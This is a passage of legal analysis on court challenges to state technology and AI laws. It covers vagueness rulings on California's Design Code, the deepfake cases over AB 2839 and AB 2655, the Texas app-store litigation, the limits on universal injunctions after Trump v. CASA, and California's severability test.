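- collect, sell, share or keep information that it doesn't need to provide the service, without a compelling reason of the same kind;
- use a child's information for a new purpose, again without such a reason; or
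- use "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that substantially impair a user's choices, to get children to hand over extra information, give up privacy protections or do anything materially detrimental to themselves.

California's lawyers gave "materially detrimental" its ordinary meaning, a meaningful harm to a child's health or happiness. Their examples included using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend gambling. The judges regarded these as extreme cases and asked about harder ones, such as lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. They found nothing in the code that a business could use to determine which of those count.

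Harm to any single child can also count. A feature might be good for nearly all of the ten million children who use it and still keep one awake. If a regulator thought that child's lost sleep was material, the business could be liable. A business therefore can't protect itself by studying how children usually react.

The state had a better-known source for "best interests", the standard California family courts use to decide custody. But a family judge applies it to one child, with evidence about that child's circumstances, and the state's highest court has said that bright-line rules are inappropriate in custody cases. The Design Code makes a business apply the standard in advance to every child who can reach its service. The judges held that the phrase does not give fair notice without evidence about an individual child.

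Legislatures often try to save a vague standard by punishing only people who knew, or had reason to know, what they were doing. This can work when it is clear what they had to know. A federal drug law, for example, punishes people who possess pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, with reasonable cause to believe that someone will make illegal drugs from it. Guilt depends on the facts the defendant knew, and everyone understands what making illegal drugs means. The Design Code's "reason to know" requirement didn't fix the vagueness because what the business had to know was itself unclear. A video site may know that autoplay keeps some children up late without knowing whether that is a material detriment. The definition of dark patterns didn't help, since it describes the interface and not the harm.

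The ruling is more persuasive about "materially detrimental" than about "best interests". In the provisions on profiling, collecting unnecessary data and using data for new purposes, "best interests" appears only in an exception. A business that collects only the data it needs, and uses it only for the original purpose, never has to decide what is in children's best interests. The judges did not discuss this difference in their vagueness analysis. NetChoice could answer that a company unsure what the exception covers will give up uses that the legislature meant to allow. That is a real drawback, but it seems less unfair than punishing a company under a prohibition it can't understand.

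California's clear examples of harm don't save a vague law, though they would have counted in its favour in an overbreadth case. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the theory that a vague provision is valid merely because some conduct plainly falls within it. A vagueness challenge therefore takes relatively little evidence to prepare. NetChoice needed the text of the code and a few realistic hard cases, not declarations from hundreds of companies.

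Under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), plaintiffs whose own conduct a law clearly forbids can't challenge it as vague for other people. If a court does strike down a law as vague, the legislature can try again with more precise wording. That wouldn't fix a law struck down because its aim was to suppress an opinion.

A law that names specific harms may still be too vague. Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 forbids social media platforms to use a design, algorithm or feature that they know, or should know through reasonable care, causes a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. These harms are much more specific than damage to "well-being", but the act, like the Design Code, refers to "a user". One unusually vulnerable person might therefore be enough for liability, and a platform may be unable to tell what caused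 that person's illness. Timothy Brooks, a federal judge in Arkansas, preliminarily blocked the provision as probably too vague. A companion law, Act 900, bars platforms from encouraging addiction or compulsive behaviour in minors. Its wording is closer to California's because it leaves platforms to work out when a habit becomes a compulsion.

### California's two deepfake laws

In September 2024 California enacted two laws on deceptive election media. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute it, and AB 2655 to large online platforms that host it. Christopher Kohls, whose mock campaign ad used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both in *Kohls v. Bonta*, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert. The social network X and the video site Rumble challenged AB 2655. Judge John Mendez ruled against the state on both laws in August 2025, for different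 reasons.

AB 2655 made platforms remove some deceptive posts about candidates and elections, label others, and give Californians a way to report them. It conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which forbids treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of its users' posts and overrides inconsistent state laws. Mendez's reasoning appears in the *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), which the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom filed for Rumble and the humorists. He held that removing posts is a publisher's work, that adding labels is similar to editing, and that the reporting duty depends on the other two. He also held that Section 230 separately protects services that give users the technical means to restrict content, so the state could not penalize a platform because it disliked the platform's reporting tool.

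Legislative staff had predicted a Section 230 challenge in a committee report. The law also placed a heavy practical burden on platforms. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review posts by hand. Platforms had 36 hours to act on some reports. A reviewer might have to find out what a candidate for a small city council had really said to decide whether a video was deceptive. Alliance Defending Freedom counted at least 866 candidates covered in the 2026 elections, not counting write-ins.

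A Section 230 challenge needs no First Amendment weighing, and Judge Mendez did not reach the platforms' free speech claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) declares that applying the law to any provider of an interactive computer service violates Section 230. This resembles the argument in the charity case, since every platform has the same defence. But the declaration is framed as an as-applied ruling for X and Rumble, and the injunction against enforcing the law protects only those two companies.

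California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any other provider, and the humorists agreed that Mendez need not decide their constitutional claims. The agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit vacates his judgment. The state appealed on September 19, 2025, disputing only whether the law treats platforms as publishers. In their March 2026 answering brief, the challengers also ask the Ninth Circuit to find that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment and is vague, so the law could stay blocked even if they lose on Section 230.

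AI developers can't count on the same Section 230 defence. It protects a service from liability for information that someone else provides, and a company whose chatbot writes a false statement may itself be the provider of that statement. Section 230 was also little help to Kohls because he makes his own videos, so his challenge to AB 2839 depended on the Constitution.

### Why AB 2839 failed

AB 2839 restricted digitally created or altered audio and video that a reasonable person would mistake for authentic. It covered, for example, a fake recording of a candidate that was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fake footage of voting machines that was likely to undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages. Candidates could post fakes of themselves, and satirists could post parodies, if they added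 a disclaimer.

Mendez found that these rules discriminated in three ways in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The law applied only to particular subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It was viewpoint-based because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered one. It also treated candidates, broadcasters and websites more leniently than ordinary speakers. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which both sides agreed was the minimum standard.

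California compared AB 2839 to the established rules against defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that those rules generally require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and let almost anyone sue. But he accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections. The legislature had pointed to the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote.

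The law failed because California had not shown that narrower measures would be inadequate. It could have banned only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or speech that actually intimidates voters. It could have allowed only harmed candidates to sue. The state's expert said deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct, but the plaintiffs' expert described crowdsourced notes on X as a working alternative. Mendez probably gave too much credit to the notes, which can't do much about a fake recording that circulates on the eve of an election. The narrower bans are a stronger objection to the law, since one might have covered the New Hampshire robocalls.

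California also asked Mendez to compare the law's valid and invalid applications, as *Moody* requires. He refused to uphold the law on that basis, relying on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks, holding that a viewpoint-based law is invalid even if it has some permissible applications. Mendez accepted that AB 2839 would catch some defamation and fraud, which states may punish. But he thought the law discriminated every time the state applied it, and he also found that its invalid applications would regularly outweigh the valid ones.

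*Iancu* supports Mendez on viewpoint discrimination. It is less clear that a challenger can use the same shortcut against a law that singles out a subject without favouring a side, although his opinion groups the two kinds of law together. A narrow ban on lying about polling hours is content-based, because officials must look at what the speaker said, yet Mendez himself suggested that such a ban might be valid. A challenger who can prove only that a law is content-based should still be ready to show that it fails strict scrutiny in most of its applications.

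AB 2839 was also vague. Whether a fake video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. Mendez gave the example of a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's base and anger everyone else. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody that started the case. That hurt the state's position, because speakers can hardly be expected to know what the law covers if the office that enforces it won't say.

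The disclaimer for satire did not save the law. Its text had to be so large that it would often fill the screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He found AB 2839 invalid both on its face and as applied to the three plaintiffs, so they have a second basis for keeping the injunction if a higher court thinks his facial analysis was too quick.

The judge's preliminary injunction of October 2024 left one piece of AB 2839 enforceable, a disclosure rule for audio-only recordings. By August 2025 he had changed his mind. The rule applied to candidates who portray themselves, and he saw no reason to require labels on their recordings but not on more harmful fakes. The final order covers the whole law, but it protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement by the attorney general and the secretary of state. It does not protect X and Rumble, which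 won against AB 2655.

### Disagreement over the Texas app-store law

AB 2839 directly restricted a certain kind of speech. Challengers have a harder task when the content-based words are in a definition or an exception and the law's duties mention no subject or viewpoint. Judges have divided on this point over the Texas App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420, the parental consent law that the Supreme Court has let Texas enforce for now. The law requires consent for app downloads and in-app purchases, and it makes app stores verify users' ages and developers give their apps age ratings.

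The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a student organization, challenged the act in separate suits. On December 23, 2025, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas applied strict scrutiny and preliminarily blocked the act in both cases. He denied the state's request to suspend his injunction in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then suspended the injunctions while it considers the state's appeals.

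The Fifth Circuit gave its reasons for suspending the injunctions on June 4, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Because the order is a prediction about the appeal, nearly every point in it is qualified with "likely". One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed to suspend the injunctions but did not join the court's reasoning.

Pitman had focused on two exceptions to the parental consent rule, one for emergency services and one for organizations that run college admission tests, and treated them as coverage definitions that affected the whole act. The appeals judges thought this was probably a mistake because both exceptions apply only to parental consent and appear outside the act's definitions. They also doubted that either exception is content-based, since the emergency exception depends on why someone needs the service and the testing exception depends on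 who runs the app. They added that if the testing exception did cause a problem, a court could remove it and leave the rest in place.

The judges also disagreed with Pitman about the level of scrutiny. In their view, an app store's listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. The act would therefore face intermediate scrutiny at most, and they thought it would survive that review. They suggested in a footnote that the act might not regulate speech at all.

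The point about exceptions is convincing, because a special rule for a testing company's app has little bearing on whether Texas may require age ratings for games. Treating downloads as commercial speech is more doubtful. A newspaper's app listing may be an advertisement, but a teenager who can't download the app also loses a way to read the newspaper. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to minors, even though a sale is commercial. Texas can distinguish that case, because California had singled out violent games, while SB 2420 covers apps of every kind.

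The Fifth Circuit was also more tolerant of general language than the Ninth. SB 2420 requires developers to notify app stores when they "materially" change how an app works. Pitman found this vague, but the appeals judges thought a change is material if it could influence a parent's decision to let a child keep using the app. They also noted that a developer isn't liable for a wrong age rating if it applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. The Design Code gave businesses no comparable way to know they had complied with its ban on material detriment. The two rulings may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because California tied "material" to a child's happiness rather than to a parent's decision.

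The Fifth Circuit faulted Pitman for skipping the comparison that *Moody* requires, and thought it highly unlikely that the plaintiffs could meet the standard. In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes all mandatory online age checks, criticizes the court for first lifting the injunctions without an opinion. He says such an order is almost impossible to appeal. The court issued an opinion in June, so his objection applies to the period before it.

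Both sets of plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunctions, and it refused on July 6 (Mealey's, *High Court Leaves In Place Stay Of Injunctions Blocking Enforcement Of App Law*, 2026). The Court gave no reasons (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026), so its refusal doesn't endorse the Fifth Circuit's view of exceptions or of commercial speech. The appeals continue, and the student group has asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold Pitman's ruling (MLex, *Students ask US appeals court to affirm injunction against Texas app store law*).

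Some trial judges have given exceptions more weight, including in the rulings that NetChoice cited to the Ninth Circuit against the Design Code. In one, an Ohio judge found a law content-based partly because it exempted product reviews and established media outlets, but NetChoice has since lost that case on appeal.

The Fifth Circuit may soon say more about facial challenges. In July 2026, three of its judges partly upheld a block on a different Texas law, which requires companies to filter what minors see. In October, the court agreed to rehear the case with all its active judges, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

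## Who an injunction protects

A company can persuade a judge that an AI law is invalid for everyone and still win an order that protects nobody else. For example, Judge Mendez ruled that California's AB 2839 is invalid on its face, but his order protects only the three plaintiffs.

Courts have often assumed that an order should reach as far as the reasoning behind it. In its SB 976 ruling, the Ninth Circuit described NetChoice as wanting relief "for the world at large under a facial challenge". In *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), the Supreme Court similarly said that officials may not enforce an overbroad law against anyone until a court narrows it.

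In *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975), three bars raised the same objection to a New York town's ban on topless dancing. The Supreme Court agreed that the ban was probably overbroad, but said that an injunction can stop enforcement only "with respect to the particular federal plaintiffs". Two of the bars had obeyed the ban while they sued, and they kept their injunction. The third had gone back to topless dancing and been charged, so it had to make its constitutional arguments in the criminal case.

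### *Trump v. CASA*

Despite *Doran*, universal injunctions became common, until the Supreme Court restricted them in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were there unlawfully. Individuals, organizations and states sued, and judges in Maryland, Washington and Massachusetts each barred officials from applying the order to anyone. The government asked the justices to limit those injunctions to the plaintiffs, but not to decide whether the order was constitutional.

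Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, began with the source of federal courts' power to issue injunctions. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave them jurisdiction over suits "in equity", the branch of law in which English chancery judges ordered people to do or stop doing things. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the Court had held that the act authorizes only the kinds of remedy that courts of equity traditionally gave when the country was founded. A modern remedy must be analogous to one of these, though it doesn't have to match exactly.

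Justice Barrett found no historical counterpart to the universal injunction. Chancery suits were between particular parties, and American courts followed the same practice. In *Scott v. Donald* (1897), state officials had confiscated a man's alcohol. He asked for an order protecting everyone in his position, but the Supreme Court protected only him. By some accounts, no federal court issued a universal injunction until 1963. One study counted about 127 from 1963 to 2023, including 96 under the four presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden.

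The challengers argued that the universal injunction descended from the "bill of peace", a chancery suit in which a few people could represent a group with a common claim, such as a lord's tenants or the lead miners of a parish. Barrett replied that these groups were small and close-knit, and that the result bound every member, win or lose. A universal injunction helps people outside the case if the plaintiff wins but does not bind them if the plaintiff loses. She thought the bill of peace had instead developed into the class action.

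The challengers also relied on the principle that a court of equity may give "complete relief". Barrett accepted the principle but said it means complete relief for the plaintiffs. If a woman sues a neighbour who plays loud music all night, the judge can only order the neighbour to turn it down, which also helps everyone else on the street. That benefit is incidental, and only the woman who sued can enforce the order if the music starts again. The citizenship order, unlike the noise, could be blocked for the plaintiffs alone. An injunction covering a pregnant plaintiff's child gives her complete relief, and extending it to other people's children would add nothing to it.

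Complete relief is also a maximum, so a judge may give less. Justice Thomas stressed this in a concurrence and warned judges not to bring back universal injunctions under another name. In his view, an order may benefit people outside the case only when it is "all but impossible" to write one that doesn't.

Barrett left the lower courts to decide whether the states themselves needed a universal injunction. The states had argued that they did, because families move across state lines and the states would otherwise have to check the citizenship of every child who claimed benefits. She did not decide whether the Constitution forbids universal injunctions, so Congress might be able to authorize them. She also did not decide whether courts can still set aside a federal agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, though that would not help a company fighting a state statute.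 An essay at Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that *CASA* may matter less in practice than many people expect, partly because some plaintiffs can't get complete relief without an order that also covers people outside the case.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, disputed the history. One of her examples is a 1913 challenge by two newspaper publishers to a federal disclosure law that made papers report their editors, owners and circulation. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court stopped officials from enforcing the law against the publisher that had asked for help and against "other newspaper publishers". Another is *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), in which the Court upheld an order that blocked Oregon's compulsory public schooling law for everyone, although only two private schools had sued.

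Barrett answered that these cases came more than a century too late to show what equity allowed in 1789, and that nobody in them had argued about how far the order should reach. Sotomayor had a better point about *Ex parte Young*, the 1908 decision that lets people sue state officials to stop enforcement. English chancery judges could not issue injunctions against the Crown's officers, so a strict historical test would also rule out the ordinary plaintiff-only injunction. Barrett traced *Young* suits to older orders that stopped officers from committing civil wrongs. The resemblance is fairly loose, and it is not obvious why the bill of peace had to resemble the universal injunction more closely.

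Justice Jackson went further in a separate dissent, arguing that courts must be able to make the executive follow the law towards everyone. Barrett replied that this would make every trial judge's opinion binding nationwide. If a judge in Alaska held a criminal statute unconstitutional, she wrote, nobody would think that prosecutors in Maryland had to stop enforcing it.

### State laws and *Labrador v. Poe*

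*CASA* concerned an executive order, but it also governs federal suits against state statutes, because a federal judge's power to block either comes from the same 1789 act. Barrett described the question as covering any "executive or legislative policy", and she relied on *Scott* and *Doran*, which involved a state law and a town ordinance. The term "universal injunction" includes statewide orders as well as nationwide ones, as a 2024 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out.

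In *Labrador v. Poe* (2024), the Supreme Court narrowed an order against a state law. Idaho had banned several kinds of medical treatment intended to change a child's sex, from puberty blockers to surgery. Two children who wanted puberty blockers and estrogen sued with their parents, and the district judge barred the state from enforcing any part of the law against anyone. In April 2024, the justices suspended his order, except that the two plaintiffs could still get the treatments they had sought.

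The justices narrowed the order so that it protected only the children in the case and covered only the treatments the plaintiffs had sought. Justice Gorsuch complained in a concurrence that the judge had blocked the ban on surgery although nobody in the case wanted surgery. The judge had made the order broad partly to keep the children anonymous, since officials would need to know who the children were to exempt only them. Gorsuch suggested a sealed order, shown only to the relevant officials and the children's doctors. The Court itself gave no reasons, but SCOTUSblog's *Labrador v. Poe* lists five justices who wrote or joined opinions supporting the result, and all five were in the *CASA* majority a year later.

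*CASA* doesn't limit state courts, whose powers come from state law. A company could bring its First Amendment claim in state court and, if state law allows, ask for an order covering everyone. But the state's lawyers could usually move the case to federal court.

### Who the orders against technology laws cover

Most recent orders against state technology laws protect a specific group. The Montana order covers the two plaintiffs. In December 2025, Judge John deGravelles permanently barred Louisiana from enforcing its age-verification law against Meta, YouTube, X and other major social media companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025). NetChoice had sued on their behalf, and the state appealed.

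Some orders are less clear about whom they protect. The Ninth Circuit upheld both the as-applied and the facial challenge to California's rule on like counts and told the district judge to block "the provision's enforcement". That phrase, from the court staff's summary, doesn't mention NetChoice's members. But a company outside NetChoice would be unwise to rely on it, because the state could argue that *CASA* limits the order to the members.

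A state can also choose not to enforce a law against parties that the court's order does not protect. California did this with AB 2655 when it agreed to treat every platform like the two that had won. Officials may prefer such an agreement to a series of suits they expect to lose, but they can attach conditions to it.

### The Mississippi injunction

An injunction can be narrower than the reasoning behind it, as happened with Mississippi's HB 1126. The 2024 law makes social media sites verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account, and try to keep harmful material away from minors. NetChoice brought a facial challenge. In July 2024, Judge Halil Ozerden found the law probably invalid on its face but barred the state only from enforcing it against NetChoice and its members. The Fifth Circuit (2025) threw out that order the following April because he had not done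 the analysis that *Moody* requires.

NetChoice then added as-applied claims, and Ozerden decided only those. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, June 18, 2025), he blocked the law for eight named members: Dreamwidth, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, X and YouTube. Three of them had submitted statements about how the law affected them. His reasoning was much narrower than in 2024, but the order protected almost the same companies because the 2024 order had also covered only NetChoice's members.

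The second order lasted a month before the Fifth Circuit suspended it on July 17 without explanation. NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the order, but the justices refused on August 14 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional" but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it. The case was back before the Fifth Circuit in February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NetChoice back in appeals court over injunction on Mississippi age assurance law*.

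Ozerden's order protected only NetChoice's members, so Mississippi's law had bound every other social media site for more than a year. *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children's access to social media to remain* reports that Attorney General Lynn Fitch told the justices NetChoice had not identified any site that had shut down or struggled to comply in that time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small site that breaks the law unnoticed, or spends money it can't spare, has no reason to tell NetChoice. Eight days after the Supreme Court's decision, the social network Bluesky, which the order did not protect, blocked users in Mississippi rather than comply.

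### Suing through an association

A trade association can win protection for many companies in one suit. Under *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), it must show that its members could sue on their own, that the case is relevant to its purpose, and that neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

The last requirement defeated NetChoice's as-applied challenge to the feed rules in California's SB 976. NetChoice conceded that each member's algorithm is different, so the Ninth Circuit held that the district judge could reasonably insist on hearing from the members themselves. The court also let NetChoice challenge the like-count rule on its members' behalf, because it restricted them all in the same way. Ozerden likewise let NetChoice represent all eight companies in Mississippi, where each had to verify ages and get parents' consent.

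AI developers can expect the same division. If a law requires developers to publish safety plans, an association could probably challenge it on behalf of every member it covers. But if a law restricts what chatbots may say to teenagers, and the outcome depends on whether a company deliberately trained its model to express certain views, each developer may have to join the suit and explain its training, which many would rather keep secret.

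An association also has to decide whether to name its members. In *CASA*, the government objected to orders that protected people the complaints did not identify, and the Court did not decide the point. Naming the members, as Ozerden did, avoids that objection. Companies that join after the association wins may not be protected. In March 2024, a federal judge in Alabama held a law on reporting company ownership unconstitutional in a suit by the National Small Business Association. The US Treasury treated the ruling as covering only businesses that were members on the day of the judgment.

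Groups of users face a harder problem because these laws usually regulate companies. Suppose a student wins an order letting her download apps without a parent's consent. Officials could no longer penalize an app store for serving her, but the store would still have to check everyone else and may not make an exception for one person. Her lawyers could argue that complete relief requires a broader order. In July 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected a student group's case before reaching that question, holding that the students lacked standing, but kept an injunction that trade associations had won against Texas's content-filtering law, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (2026). The full court has decided to rehear the case, so neither holding is settled.

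### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, and an injunction protects the whole class. Kavanaugh pointed out in *CASA* that a class could cover a state, a region or the whole country. Two weeks after the decision, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of children affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for all of them.

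Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a class must be too large for everyone to join the suit individually, and its members must share questions of law or fact. Its representatives must have claims typical of the class and protect the other members' interests. Justice Alito warned in his concurrence that if judges apply these conditions loosely, the universal injunction will "return from the grave".

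Judges commonly accept a class of 40 or more as large enough for a class action and doubt those below about 20. If an AI law covers only the handful of companies that train the largest models, a class action is probably unavailable because those companies can all sue. Several hundred small developers would be numerous enough, and if they all have to file the same report, they share the main legal question. The class would be much harder to certify if the law affected each product differently.

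Unlike a universal injunction, a class action also carries the risk that a loss will bind every class member. A small developer could lose its constitutional claim in a case that someone else ran badly.

### Suits by the federal government

An order in favour of the United States can stop a state from enforcing a law against anyone. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the federal government won an order blocking several parts of an Arizona immigration law because they conflicted with federal law. In such a case, the state injures the federal government by interfering with its policy, and an order that protected only a few residents would not cure that injury. The situation is similar to Barrett's example of the noisy neighbour, so such orders will probably survive *CASA*.

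The AI Litigation Task Force is potentially a more powerful challenger of state AI laws than any company. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set it up in the Justice Department solely to challenge those laws. The order lists two main grounds, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it, and also covers laws that are otherwise unlawful.

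Either ground would be hard to win on. Congress has not passed a general AI statute that state laws could conflict with, and an executive order can't override state law by itself. The Supreme Court took a narrow view of the interstate commerce argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs.

The First Amendment would often be a stronger ground, but free speech rights belong to the companies and their users. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the attorney general could not sue over violations of individuals' constitutional rights without permission from Congress. Alito raised a similar doubt in *CASA* about states that sue on behalf of their residents. The task force may therefore do more for free speech claims by supporting companies' suits than by bringing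 its own. An injunction in such a suit would protect the company that sued.

A company that relies on the federal government to challenge a state AI law also depends on federal politics. The Justice Department chooses which state laws to challenge, and a new administration can drop a case that developers were counting on.

### What a ruling does for outsiders

A decision's reasoning matters most to companies that the order does not protect. If an appeals court holds a reporting duty invalid for every developer (a facial ruling), the next developer in that circuit can file a short motion citing the decision and expect to win. If the court holds the duty invalid only for one company's unusual product (an as-applied ruling), the next developer has to prove its own case. A facial ruling therefore helps other developers more, even when the two orders protect the same parties.

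Officials also have reason to stop enforcing a law once an appeals court has ruled against them, since they would probably lose each new suit and have to pay the winner's lawyers. But they don't have to stop, and state judges are generally free to disagree with a federal appeals court about the Constitution. If the law lets private people sue, a company could still be sued before a state judge who thinks the law is valid.

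An outsider may also be able to use someone else's final judgment. Under a doctrine called nonmutual issue preclusion, a party that has fully argued an issue and lost may be barred from arguing it again against a new opponent. Barrett noted that the doctrine never applies against the federal government. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states get the same protection. A preliminary injunction is usually too tentative to have this effect, so the doctrine would help only after years of litigation.

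### A market with few large developers

Party-limited orders could have uneven effects in AI because a few companies serve most of the users. Suppose a state makes 40 developers publish safety reports, and five of them account for 95% of use. If those five sue together and win, the state can no longer enforce the law against the developers of the systems it was mainly worried about. The other 35 companies, which probably have less money for lawyers and compliance staff, still have to publish.

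But if a small developer sues alone and wins, almost the whole market stays under the law. xAI's suit over AB 2013 is an intermediate case. If xAI wins, it can stop publishing summaries of its training data, while competitors that did not sue must keep publishing theirs. Some might sue too, but others might decide that another lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, especially after they have published.

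Complete relief is also hard to define because AI companies depend on each other. Thousands of businesses build products on other companies' models. If a state law applies to both the developer of a model and the businesses that use it, an order protecting only the developer leaves its customers subject to the law, and they may switch to another model or leave the state. The developer could argue that its relief isn't complete unless the order protects customers too. A judge who follows Thomas would probably answer that lost sales don't make a narrower order impossible. The problem is worse for a developer that lets anyone download and modify its model, because it may not know who its users are.

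### The dispute over party-limited relief

The main argument for party-limited orders, as for as-applied suits, is that courts have the power to decide cases, not to legislate. Suspending a law for people who never sued looks more like legislating. In *Labrador*, for example, the judge suspended a ban on surgery even though nobody had shown the ban to be invalid.

Defenders of party-limited relief also point to forum shopping. When any judge can block a policy everywhere, plaintiffs file where they expect a sympathetic judge, and a single loss blocks the policy even if the government wins every other case. They also object that important questions reach the Supreme Court before several lower courts have considered them. Sotomayor accepted much of this. She thought universal injunctions might be a bad idea in the typical case but were justified against an order as plainly unlawful as the one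 on citizenship.

The forum-shopping argument against broad injunctions is weaker when the challenged law is a state law. A company challenging a Montana law normally has to sue in Montana, which has a single federal district, and the order can't suspend other states' laws. Plaintiffs have more choice in a large state such as Texas, but far less than when they challenge a federal policy. The argument about one-sided stakes still applies. A trade group and a student organization filed separate suits against the Texas app-store law, and if either could have won an order protecting everyone, Texas would have had to win both suits to enforce the law.

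Critics say party-limited orders treat people unequally and multiply lawsuits. Two companies with identical products can have different duties because only one of them sued. Each new plaintiff has to pay to litigate a question a court has already decided, and judges have to spend time deciding it again. Supporters reply that class actions and precedent address these problems, and that anyone who wants protection can ask for it. They also argue that the law has always given more to people who sue.

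Kavanaugh, who joined the *CASA* majority, conceded that a patchwork of orders is often unworkable for a major new law. He proposes that the Supreme Court step in early and set one interim rule for everyone. The Mississippi case is a discouraging example, because the justices achieved uniformity by leaving every site subject to a law that Kavanaugh himself thought was probably unconstitutional.

Party-limited relief, like the preference for as-applied suits, is hardest to defend when every developer has the same duty and that duty is invalid for the same reason for all of them. Limiting relief to the parties then does little except make each developer bring its own suit. A lawsuit may cost a small developer more than obeying an invalid rule, so the developer will probably obey.

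## Severability: what survives when part of a statute falls

A developer that wins an injunction may still have to obey most of the statute it challenged, because a court can sever the invalid part and let officials enforce the rest. If the invalid part is not severable, the court also blocks enforcement of duties that are constitutional.

Federal judges apply state law when deciding whether the rest of a state statute survives. *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996) concerned a Utah statute that restricted abortions up to 20 weeks in one provision and later abortions in another. After the first provision was held invalid, a federal appeals court decided that Utah's legislators would not have wanted the second one alone. The Supreme Court reversed because the legislators had written into the statute that they would have passed each provision even if others were invalid.

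A challenger who wants an entire statute blocked has to raise severability. In 2025 NetChoice asked a federal court to block all of SB 1144, a California law on online marketplaces, but it did not argue that the legislature would have rejected the law without the provisions it challenged. The judge therefore considered only those provisions and did not block the others.

### California's three requirements

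The California Supreme Court explained the state's severability test in *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011). A judge looks first for a severability clause, in which the legislature declares that the valid parts should survive. Such a clause creates a presumption in favour of severing, but the invalid part must also be grammatically, functionally and volitionally separable from the rest.

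Grammatical separability means a court can remove the invalid part of a statute without damaging the wording or coherence of what remains. Suppose section 1 of a law requires AI developers to publish a safety plan, and another clause requires "an annual audit of compliance with the plan published under section 1". If a court holds the publication duty invalid, the audit clause fails too, because it refers to a plan that nobody has to publish. A whistleblower protection section that doesn't mention the plan would survive.

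Functional separability means that the remaining provisions are complete enough to work. Suppose a statute requires developers to get a licence from a new AI board before they release a model, and a court invalidates the section creating the board. The licensing duty would still make grammatical sense, but nobody could issue a licence.

Volitional separability depends on whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the law had it known that part would be invalid. Suppose a law makes developers pay for outside audits and, in return, shields audited developers from some lawsuits. A court holds the shield invalid because it conflicts with federal law. The audit duty still makes sense and still works without the shield, but legislators may have agreed to the duty only because of it.

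*Matosantos* shows how much the outcome can depend on how a court frames the volitional question. In 2011 California passed two bills on redevelopment agencies, local bodies that used property-tax revenue to rebuild run-down areas. One bill dissolved the agencies. The other let an agency survive if the city or county that created it made payments, mainly for schools, totaling $1.7 billion statewide in the first year. The court held that the payment scheme violated the state constitution. The agencies' association then argued that the dissolution bill had to fall too, because legislators had rejected the governor's proposal to abolish the agencies outright.

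The test was whether legislators, knowing that only one part was valid, "would have preferred that part to nothing". The judges accepted that legislators had wanted both bills, but that did not settle the question, because a legislature always prefers its whole scheme to a part of it. The legislators had settled it in the second bill, with a clause providing that the dissolution bill should survive if the payments did not. The association had sued to save its members from both bills, but the ruling left them without even the option of paying to stay open.

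Another clause in the second bill provided that its remaining sections should fail along with the payment scheme. The court treated that clause as conclusive too. A general severability clause carries less weight, because it does not address any particular combination of valid and invalid parts.

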